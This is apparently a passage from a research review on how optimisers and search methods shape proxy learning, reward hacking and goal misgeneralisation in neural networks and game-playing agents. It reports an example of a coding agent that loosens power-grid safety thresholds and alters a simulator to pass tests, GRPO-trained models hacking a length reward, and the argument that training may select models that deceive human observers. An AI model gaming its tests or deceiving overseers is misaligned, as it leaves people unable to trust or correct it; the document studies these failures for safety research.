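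As long as the people judge every training case correctly, the translator and the human simulator have the same loss, just as the product and the shortcut did when s was always right. If a fake diamond fools the people even once, the human simulator reproduces their mistake and gets a lower loss than the translator. A search for the lowest loss would then select the human simulator, the wrong solution, as reliably as it selected the product when s had rare exceptions.

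A preference for short programs may not break the tie in the translator's favour. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but that model has a fixed size, while the translation gets longer as the predictor becomes larger and its concepts less like human ones. For a complex enough predictor, the human simulator could be the shorter program. Christiano and colleagues see more hope in penalising computing time, since the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they also describe ways this could fail.

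In a comment on *Greed Is the Root of This Evil* (Ruthenis, 2022), the essay that makes the greed argument, Charlie Steiner points out that developers can't collect examples of an AI obeying people in the way they want, only examples in which observers think it does. A model that fits this data perfectly learns to satisfy the observers, which includes deceiving them. One remedy Steiner lists is therefore to want SGD "to be bad and get stuck on heuristics", in a training environment where the first heuristics it finds are sensible, human-scale ideas. For this to work, developers would have to know which heuristics come first, and the hospital X-ray example shows how easily they can get this wrong.

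A small numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a stronger search can turn a useful reward into a harmful one. A model has three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly but gives its highest score to the third, which is rare and bad. A single random output has an average quality of 0.74. Drawing four outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward raises the average to 0.84, because the four usually include the better common output. With 100 draws, the third output usually appears and is kept, so the average falls to 0.47. A search over all three outputs always picks the third.

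Not every flaw in a reward has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output. Such a reward still ranks the outputs correctly, so no amount of searching makes the result worse. Errors are dangerous when they are largest for the outputs a strong search would favour.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how far it is worth optimising a language model against a learned reward. A model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human raters. They trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons between pairs of responses, then selected responses that the small models scored highly. The achievable gain in the large model's score grew roughly as

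√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the optimised model moves away from its starting behaviour. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by about 40 per cent.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) report a more drastic result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment and picks the best of all possible policies according to a fixed reward for outcomes, which amounts to a global search. They prove that, under certain conditions, this agent does worse than one that acts at random, unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want. With limited optimisation, even a poor reward can lead to better results than acting at random.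 They call this "Goldilocks' Law", and recommend stopping training early or keeping the agent close to a base policy.

In one example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent manages a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator to pass the tests. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They relax this assumption only by allowing groups of outcomes to have equal value. Human preferences have much more structure than that, so the theorem probably overstates how much information a safe reward would need.

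These arguments are about how strongly any search optimises, local or global. Gradient descent can also over-optimise a flawed reward if it runs for long enough, so locality alone does not prevent this.

### The shortest path instead of the steepest

Ruthenis, by contrast, argues that better search would help. If greedy steps attach a network's decisions to early proxies, then training that took the shortest path to a perfect score, instead of the steepest, should more or less solve the problem of wrong internal goals, though Ruthenis also calls this a pipe dream.

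If "shortest" refers to distance between weight settings, gradient descent sometimes takes the shortest path already. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) shows that in linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient descent converges to the perfect solution closest to its starting point and takes a nearly direct route there. The earlier example of two weights that must add up to 1 is one case. The paper also proves an approximate version for some nonlinear models, including shallow networks, if the effect of each weight on the output changes little near the starting point. Such networks hardly learn new features, so the result doesn't cover the kind of training that the greed argument describes.

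The closest solution may also be a proxy. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, a search that stayed as close as possible to zero would favour the shortcut classifier because it had the smallest weights.

Ruthenis seems to mean a path that is short in a different sense, one that a patient designer would take by adding decision rules only once the right concept is available. This path would avoid detours through proxies, but its whole first stretch would not improve the score.

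In a comment, Jobst Heitzig suggested a more modest change under the name "stochastic cone descent". At each step, the search would consider all directions within a fixed angle of the one gradient descent would take, and choose the one that leads away from the starting point the least. Ruthenis replied that this was a change on the scale of momentum or Adam, two common refinements of gradient descent, and would not reliably stop the search from being greedy. Ruthenis now thought the only real replacement for SGD would be for people to design the AI by hand.

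Heitzig answered that neither momentum nor Adam uses the distance from the starting point. The method also differs from adding a penalty for moving away, because a penalty shifts the minima of the loss and this method does not. Heitzig had discussed it with optimisation experts, who thought it was new. Even if the method is new, Ruthenis's main concern remains. As long as the angle is less than 90 degrees, every sufficiently small step must lower the loss immediately, so nothing in the search favours building a concept before that concept lowers the loss.

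Even a search that built the concepts first would face another problem, which Erik Jenner raised about Ruthenis's other remedy of training a purely predictive model before teaching it to follow instructions. Such a model could represent what people mean by a command, but it could just as easily represent the command's literal meaning or the number in its own reward register. Jenner expected many such objectives to be simple to express in the model's terms and to earn a high reward. Removing the early heuristics would not determine which of them the model learns.

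## Experiments that replace or change the search

For networks too large to enumerate, researchers can sample solutions at random or train the same architecture on the same data with a different search method.

### Guessing weights until they fit

Guess and check implements the random draw from the previous section. It draws all of a network's weights at random, repeatedly, until the network gets every training example right. Each guess is independent of the earlier ones, so no feature can be learned first and prevent another from being learned.

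The method is extremely slow. With two classes, coin flips would label all of 16 images correctly about once in 65,000 tries, and all of 32 images about once in 4.3 billion. Researchers have therefore used the method on a few dozen images at most, usually with two classes.

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues used guess and check to argue for the volume hypothesis, which holds that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger region than those that generalise badly. SGD would then do well on new data because most of the solutions available to it generalise well, and this would be mainly due to the architecture. After correcting for the size of the weights, they found that guessed networks did about as well on new images as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss.

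Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly from between −1 and 1, a range wide enough to make the network's outputs very large. Once such a network classifies its few training images correctly, its loss and gradients are almost zero. SGD then practically stops, even if the boundary between the classes still runs close to some of the images. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because scaling a layer's weights up or down changes the size of the outputs but not which class the network predicts.

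Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check on 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3 per cent and guess and check stayed the same. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already classified every training image correctly, and in almost every case it improved their accuracy on new images. In this experiment, the networks that generalised best were a small fraction of those that fit the training images, and local search moved towards them even after every training image was classified correctly.

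The same comparison can separate the effects of the search from those of the architecture. If a change to the network affects both methods alike, the cause is the architecture, and if it affects only SGD, the cause is the search. Making the networks wider improved SGD's results but left the guessed networks about as good. Making them deeper hurt the guessed networks, and SGD's results either got worse too or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They limit the conclusion about depth to very small training sets, since deep networks do well when data are plentiful.

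### Proofs for wide and deep networks

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a task simple enough for proofs. The learner has to recover a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. In the experiments, the table has 25 entries and the learner gets 15 measurements, so infinitely many tables fit. The task is solvable because the true table has low rank. In the simplest case, rank one, each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, as in a multiplication table. The model is a product of weight matrices, as in the linear networks described earlier, though some versions add a nonlinear function between the layers.

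They prove that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the measurements. This happens because the product of very wide random matrices behaves like a table of independent random numbers. In such a table, the 15 measurements carry no information about the ten unmeasured combinations of entries, so a guess that fits the measurements is still random on those ten.

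They cite an earlier theorem that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the true table if the network has two layers with no nonlinear function and the measurements are suitably varied. From such a start, gradient descent tends to learn strong features one at a time, which favours tables of low rank. So the search probably succeeds here because of the same greedy order of learning that raises the worry about proxies.

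Depth reverses the result. The product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one, so nearly every guess has the right form, and a guess that fits the measurements is probably close to the true table. The probability of failure falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers. But the theorem assumes that the true table has rank one, so it covers only cases where the architecture's bias toward rank one matches the answer. It also assumes that the network is linear and the guesses are rescaled to a standard size.

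These are the first proofs that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent. They don't show which of the two situations applies to a practical network, since practical networks are both wide and deep. The result on depth also conflicts with Peleg and Hein's experiments on images, where adding depth made guessed networks worse.

### More training data

Other evidence favoured the volume hypothesis. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a simulation method from physics to estimate how common networks are at different levels of performance. On many tasks, the most common networks with a low training loss generalised at least as well as carefully trained ones. Yang and colleagues used much larger datasets than Peleg and Hein, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied datasets of intermediate size.

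They used networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 weights, and so 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. To estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, they ran a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and increasingly avoids combinations it has already visited often. The walk must avoid common combinations more strongly to visit all combinations equally often, so the strength of the avoidance measures how common each one is. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

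The table gives test accuracy for the smallest network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among networks that fit every training image. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small clothing images.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
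| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Gradient descent's lead shrank from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on digits, and from 27 to 9 on clothing. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the search matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This conclusion would reconcile the earlier results. The trend has exceptions. For a deeper network on digits, for example, the lead grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600.

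A lead in percentage points can also shrink because both methods are improving. In relative terms, random sampling fell further behind on digits, where the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent on 30 digits and 2.2 times as many on 600. On clothing, random sampling narrowed the gap, as the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Both measures come from experiments on small networks with two-valued weights, which need a special version of gradient descent.

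### What test accuracy leaves out

These experiments show that the search affects how well a network generalises, but they don't show whether it affects reliance on proxies, because none of them includes a shortcut that works in training and fails in the test. Pakman and colleagues point out that how well a network generalises depends on the new data as well as the training set.

SGD's advantage on ordinary tests might even come with more reliance on shortcuts. Peleg and Hein link the advantage to larger margins, which are the distances between the training images and the decision boundary. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, a preference for large margins made a linear classifier rely on an oversized shortcut instead of a perfect feature. But a conspicuous input also has a large effect on a random network's output, so guessed networks might rely on the shortcut just as much.

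This seems feasible to test. Researchers could mark Peleg and Hein's 16 training images with a bright patch that gives away the label, then test both kinds of network on images where the patch indicates the wrong class. The patch should make the training images easier to fit, so guessing should take no longer than before. Including one or two training images with the wrong patch would be slower but more informative, because it would show whether a random solution handles exceptions by using the intended feature or by memorising them.

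### Evolution strategies

Guess and check could never train a language model, but evolution strategies can. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model, added a little random noise to every weight of each copy, and scored the copies' answers. They then updated the model by the rule

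new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × noise)

after rescaling the scores so that the average score was zero. If the copies with a higher value of some weight mostly scored above average, the update raises that weight. The method uses only the scores and never computes a gradient.

Despite its name, the method is a local search, because all the copies stay close to the current model. It is also greedy, because each update moves towards the nearby copies that scored best. In effect, it estimates the slope of the average reward over a small neighbourhood of models. The usual reinforcement learning methods instead keep the weights fixed while they sample answers, and follow the slope for the current model alone. Comparing the two approaches can therefore show whether the kind of local search matters, but not what a global search would do.

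One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Qiu and colleagues compared the method with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, giving each the same number of scored training examples.

| Accuracy on Countdown (per cent) | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
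|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The smallest model almost never solved a problem at the start, so reinforcement learning had hardly any successes to reinforce and got stuck at a poor solution. A different local search, which changed the weights directly, reduced this failure because it sometimes produced a copy of the model that did better.

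The second task is more relevant to proxies because its reward has a loophole. Qiu and colleagues wanted the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give short answers, so they rewarded it for matching the length of the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for the prompt "Name one primary color". The reward doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so any three characters earn the full reward for that prompt.

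With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to hack the reward by outputting short strings of meaningless symbols. A penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour prevented this only when it was strong enough. With evolution strategies, the model never hacked the reward, even without this penalty.

| Method | Penalty strength | Average reward | Change from the original model | Reward hacking |
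|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| Evolution strategies, less noise | No penalty | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| Evolution strategies, more noise | No penalty | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

KL divergence measures the change from the original model and is zero if two models give every answer the same probability. The averages leave out the runs that hacked the reward.

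Qiu and colleagues suggest that a hack is usually fragile. If small changes to the weights ruin it, the average reward around it is low, and a method that follows this average will miss it. They also argue that reinforcement learning is more likely to find a hack by chance because it adds randomness at every word. They haven't tested either explanation directly, and they ran evolution strategies only eight times on this task, with one model and one reward.

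Even if the result holds up, it isn't evidence for global search. "Red" and three meaningless symbols earn the same reward, so enumeration would rank them equally. The model's good behaviour under evolution strategies seems to come from staying near a sensible starting point and moving only to points whose whole neighbourhood scores well. The reward was also flawed, so the experiment doesn't show which of two goals the method would learn if both scored equally under a correct reward.

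### Networks bred for their pictures

A search can also be local without pursuing a fixed goal. Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture, taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then produced a new generation by randomly altering the weights of the parents' networks and sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors chose whatever looked interesting, so someone whose picture of an egg began to look like a teapot could start breeding teapots instead.

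Kumar, Clune and colleagues (*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, 2025) took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and used SGD to train a second network to draw the same picture. The second network had the same architecture and started from random weights. The two skulls look identical. To compare the insides of the two networks, they made a picture of each neuron's response at every position in the image.

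In the Picbreeder network, the two sides of the picture are symmetric from the early layers on, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The SGD network contains irregular patterns that become symmetric only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the SGD network, changing a single weight distorts the picture and nearly always breaks the symmetry.

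Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as the symmetry, several times in separate pieces, and entangled because those pieces also affect things they shouldn't. They found the same contrast for two other pictures, and SGD produced similar disorder when they used standard ReLU neurons.

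However, the two searches differ in much more than greed. Picbreeder had human judges, no fixed target and networks that grew as they evolved, while the SGD network started from random weights and had to copy a finished picture. Kumar and colleagues also had to rearrange the evolved networks into regular layers first, because SGD couldn't reproduce the picture with the original connections. They expect similar disorder from evolutionary algorithms that pursue a single fixed target, and they think SGD might avoid it by searching for novelty instead. Their view implies that the fixed target may contribute to the disorder as much as the gradient does.

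Picbreeder is still the closest existing thing to the patient search that Ruthenis wanted, because a useful structure could survive there before it served any final goal. But the two skull networks give the same output for every pixel, so neither fails in a new situation, and comparing them doesn't provide evidence about proxies in the usual sense. Kumar and colleagues worry that a fractured network would generalise badly where training data are sparse, and would be harder to build on. They report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, which they take as a hint that this happens in large models. Nobody has bred a language model the way visitors bred pictures on Picbreeder, so GPT-3 can't be compared with one.

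### Optimisers that change the order of learning

Developers of large models rarely use plain SGD. They usually use Adam, which divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. Muon does something similar for a whole matrix of weights by splitting each update into separate directions and giving them all the same strength.

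Adam and Muon are as local as SGD, and in simplified form both are also greedy. The direction in which the loss falls fastest depends on the measure of step length. Plain gradient descent uses straight-line distance, simplified Adam uses the largest change to any single weight, and simplified Muon uses the most that the update can stretch an input. Experiments with these optimisers therefore keep the search local and greedy while changing which features the network learns first.

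Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam relies less on simple features than SGD does. In their main example, one class of points forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two, at the upper and lower right. The best boundary between the classes is bent. The researchers prove that gradient descent lines up every neuron with the horizontal axis and learns a straight boundary, while simplified Adam uses both coordinates and learns a bent one. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss. In experiments, Adam also did better than SGD on six datasets with misleading features, including Waterbirds, CelebA and Shah and colleagues' digits and photographs.

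*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, March 2026) complicates this picture. It starts with Saxe and colleagues' two-layer linear network, in which gradient descent learns strong features long before weak ones. Under simplified Muon, the network finishes learning weaker features first, and the long plateaus disappear. The network's response to a feature is the product of two weights, and both grow at the same constant rate whatever the feature's strength. Starting from nearly zero, each weight is about t after time t, so the response is about t² until it reaches the feature's strength and stops growing. A feature of strength 0.25 is therefore complete at t = 0.5, and one of strength 1 at t = 1.

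To see how this affects shortcuts, they trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and added one bright pixel to each image, in a different place for each digit, so that both the pixel and the digit's shape always indicated the right label. They then tested the networks on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the place for a different digit.

At the pixel's standard brightness, SGD relied less on the shortcut than Muon did. When the digit and the pixel conflicted, the SGD network usually followed the digit, while the Muon network usually followed the pixel. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon eventually did better than SGD on digits alone. This fits the theory that SGD concentrates on the dominant feature, which helps if that feature is the intended one, while Muon learns both at the same time. Adam was also sometimes worse than SGD, so it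 does not always resist shortcuts.

The networks represented both features whichever optimiser had trained them, since a simple classifier trained on the last hidden layer could read off the digit or the pixel perfectly. As with Waterbirds, accuracy depended on how much weight the output gave to each feature. The comparison across brightness levels used each network's best accuracy at any point in training, so its result also depends on knowing when to stop training.

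Learning everything at once hurt generalization on tasks with a common underlying rule. In one task, a linear network had to translate the numbers 1 to 4 from seven input formats into seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. With SGD, the network learned strong features first, which led it to a single rule that worked for every format, so it also got the other pairings right. With simplified Muon, it reached an equally low training loss but learned the 14 pairings separately and failed on the rest.

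Dragutinović and colleagues found the same difference in a two-layer Transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. They trained it on steps of 1, 2 and 3 forwards and 1 and 3 backwards. After training with SGD, but not with Muon, the model could also count backwards in twos. But SGD lost this advantage when they used cross-entropy loss or added either of two standard Transformer components, so the result may not carry over to language models.

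### The same shortcut on four inputs or 196

The form of a shortcut can matter as much as its strength. In *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (November 2026), Treny Ortega compared SGD with the usual L2 penalty on large weights to AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks all the weights a little at every step. A small ReLU network had to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, and extra inputs carried a shortcut that was right 95 per cent of the time. The shortcut was either on four inputs, like a coloured patch in a corner, or spread over 196 inputs with the same total strength, like a faint tint.

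The table shows accuracy on new digits with the shortcut reversed, for networks with the same training loss. All of them scored at least 93 per cent with the shortcut removed, so a low score in the table means that the network followed the shortcut when the two clues disagreed.

| Accuracy with the shortcut reversed (per cent) | On 4 inputs | On 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with a penalty on large weights | 46.9 | 46.9 |
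| AdamW | 76.8 | 24.0 |
| SGD with a cap on each weight | 76.4 | 20.8 |

The concentrated and spread-out versions of the shortcut are mathematically the same problem for SGD with the usual penalty, because the penalty depends only on the total size of the weights. AdamW was 29.9 points better than SGD on the concentrated shortcut and 22.9 points worse on the spread-out one. A benchmark with only one of these shortcuts could have made either optimiser look safer, depending on which one it included.

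The last row of the table helps to explain the reversal. Under certain conditions, AdamW's weight decay acts like a cap B on the size of each weight. A neuron that responds to a shortcut spread evenly over k inputs then has a response of at most B√k, which is 2B for four inputs and 14B for 196. The cap therefore limits the response to a concentrated shortcut much more than the response to a spread-out one. Treny Ortega put such a cap on plain SGD, without Adam's rescaling, and got almost the same reversal.

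The effect depends on the shortcut being neither too strong nor too unreliable. When the researcher mixed the digit and shortcut inputs, the cap no longer explained AdamW's results. In the main experiment, however, changing which weights were allowed mattered far more than changing how the search moved between them. A global search over networks with the same cap would also have seven times as much room to use the spread-out shortcut as the concentrated one.

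## Game-playing agents that learn the wrong goal

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives a wrong label, but an agent that has learned a proxy can use all its skills over many steps to pursue the wrong goal. The claim about greedy search is mainly about such goals, and game-playing agents are the simplest systems in which researchers have studied them.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then moved the coin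 to random places within reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

This is goal misgeneralisation, as in the maze with blue doors. An agent that gets stuck or wanders has a capability failure instead. To separate the two formally, Langosco and colleagues compare whether an agent's path is better explained by a goal or by a fixed table of reactions to whatever is in front of it. In a test on computer-generated paths through a small grid, paths that led to the old location of a moved goal had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed. The figure was about 7 per cent for an agent that knew one route and moved at random everywhere else. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on watching the agent.

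Raw success rates can mislead here, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of them, compared with 55.5 per cent for a program that only moved right and sometimes jumped. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind the agent.

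When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level produced an agent that could find coins anywhere. CoinRun is now mainly of historical interest, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses it to explain the problem.

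The agent could have learned to go to the wall rather than to run right, since both proxies fit the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The network's second output, which estimated future reward and guided training, was highest just before the wall. So two parts of one network learned different proxies from the same experience.

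In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour instead of shape, although the training reward favoured neither.

### Colours, shapes and a second stage of training

These experiments examined agents after training had finished. To test whether an early proxy survives further training, researchers can train an agent to pursue one object, then train it to pursue another, and check what remains of the first preference. Brown and Young did this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), the closest test so far.

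Brown and Young trained agents, which were image networks with 4.8 million parameters, to find an object in small mazes. The object was black, red or blue, and was a cross, a plus sign, a diamond or a ring. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on a second object, which was red or black. This gave them 108 agents. They then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, repeating this 100 times for each of 276 pairs. Some pairs included a colour and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

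The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating. For 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often. Training had never required an agent to choose between two such objects, so its choices could have been erratic.

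Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But there were exceptions. The agent trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things, while the one trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses. So even small image networks trained in mazes follow no general rule about which feature becomes the goal.

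The first stage had a lasting effect. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned the new feature less strongly. For example, an agent trained on a red object and then on a red cross favoured red even more than before, but favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

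Brown and Young explain these effects with a small mathematical model in which an object's value V depends on the values of its features. If the maze contains only that object, the agent reaches it with probability eⱽ/(1 + eⱽ). Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal's V reaches a fixed target.

In a simplified version, V is the sum of the object's two feature values, all features learn equally fast, every value starts at 0, and the target is 4. Training on a red diamond brings red and diamond to 2 each. If the next goal is a red cross, red already provides 2 of the 4 points needed, so training adds only 1 to red and 1 to cross.

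| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 1 | 2 |

This model reproduces the main findings. The diamond keeps its value because the second stage never updates it, and the cross gains less because red already supplies part of the object's value, much as in gradient starvation. The model also implies that order matters only when the objects share a feature, as Brown and Young observed.

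Their full model lets some features learn faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It has 57 parameters, which they fitted to 298 agents, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted which object an agent reached more often, again leaving out near-ties.

| What the prediction used | Correct (per cent) |
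|---|---|
| Both stages, in order | 87.7 |
| Both stages, ignoring their order | 87.1 |
| The last stage only | 77.3 |

The first figure falls to 79.0 per cent when episodes in which the agent reached neither object are excluded. The model's errors were hardly larger on training sequences it had not been fitted to. An agent's earlier training therefore clearly affects its later choices, but the order of the stages makes little difference on average.

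The experiment shows that an early proxy, here a preference for blue diamonds, can survive training that does not penalise it, but not that it would survive training in which it lowered the reward. Brown and Young's analysis of persistence covers only agents that trained with one object in the maze at a time. The second stage contained no blue diamonds, so a leftover preference for them did not lower these agents' reward. Brown and Young also used only one random seed per agent, and suggest that much longer training might make the early values matter less.

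The persistence comes from the search being local. In the simplified model, a value of 4 for red and 0 for cross would solve the second task, as would 0 for red and 4 for cross. Training ends at the solution closest to where the first stage left off. A global search over the second stage's mazes would not be influenced by the first stage. But all agents that reliably reach a red cross would tie, whatever they do when they see a diamond, so the agent it chose might be no better than the one local search finds.

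### Why rare exceptions may not be enough

In CoinRun, randomizing 2 per cent of the levels made a large difference, but exceptions like these don't always work so well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. To their surprise, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

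In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain how an agent can learn the wrong goal. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy there can lose reward. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The proxy is going to that corner, so most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

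Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average reward over the training levels. Suppose the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and that 1 per cent of the levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always takes the shortest route to the corner does as well as possible in the other 99 per cent, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. In practice, training finds only an approximately optimal policy, or way of choosing actions. If it accepts any policy within a tolerance of 0.01 of the best average, it may accept the mouse that ignores the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than the tolerance. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this outcome is, because it leaves out the network's inductive bias.

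To prevent this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what it could achieve. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward it gets. The mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of at most 0.01, but its regret may be nearly 1 in a level where the cheese is close by in another direction. Minimax regret training aims to minimize the largest regret, so such a level counts however rarely it occurs. They prove that a policy that comes close to minimizing the largest regret is also close to the best on the intended reward, for any mixture of the available levels.

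In practice, a second program called the adversary selects the levels. A simple adversary samples levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret for training. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner build up in the store, and the mouse trains on them much more often than it would by chance. A more advanced adversary called ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels and keeps the new versions that have high regret.

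With ordinary sampling, the mouse learned to follow the cheese only when about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent in the same game, and some succeeded at lower shares. The best method combined ACCEL with a path-finding algorithm that calculated the highest possible reward in each level. It worked in all three games at every tested share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could succeed only if it was allowed to create some, for example by moving the cheese.

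Without the path-finding algorithm, the adversary has to estimate the highest possible reward, usually from the agent's best result so far in that level. This worked badly in a game where the agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for the chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to pick up every key. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that went after every key wasted time. Agents seldom did well in these levels by luck, so the adversary underestimated the highest possible reward and selected these levels too rarely, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary sampling.

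*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) shows how an agent's policy changes during training in the game with the cheese and the corner. The policy often stays almost the same for a long time and then changes abruptly when training finds a better strategy, much as the loss of a small network falls in steps. Under one intermediate policy, the mouse goes to the corner but, where possible, takes a shortest path that passes the cheese. How these stages unfold depends strongly on the share of distinguishing levels. If the cheese is in the corner in every training level, the mouse learns to go to the corner and gains nothing by changing. This supports the idea that proxies come first, but also shows that further training can replace them if the levels distinguish the proxy from the goal.

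### Would a global search keep the proxy?

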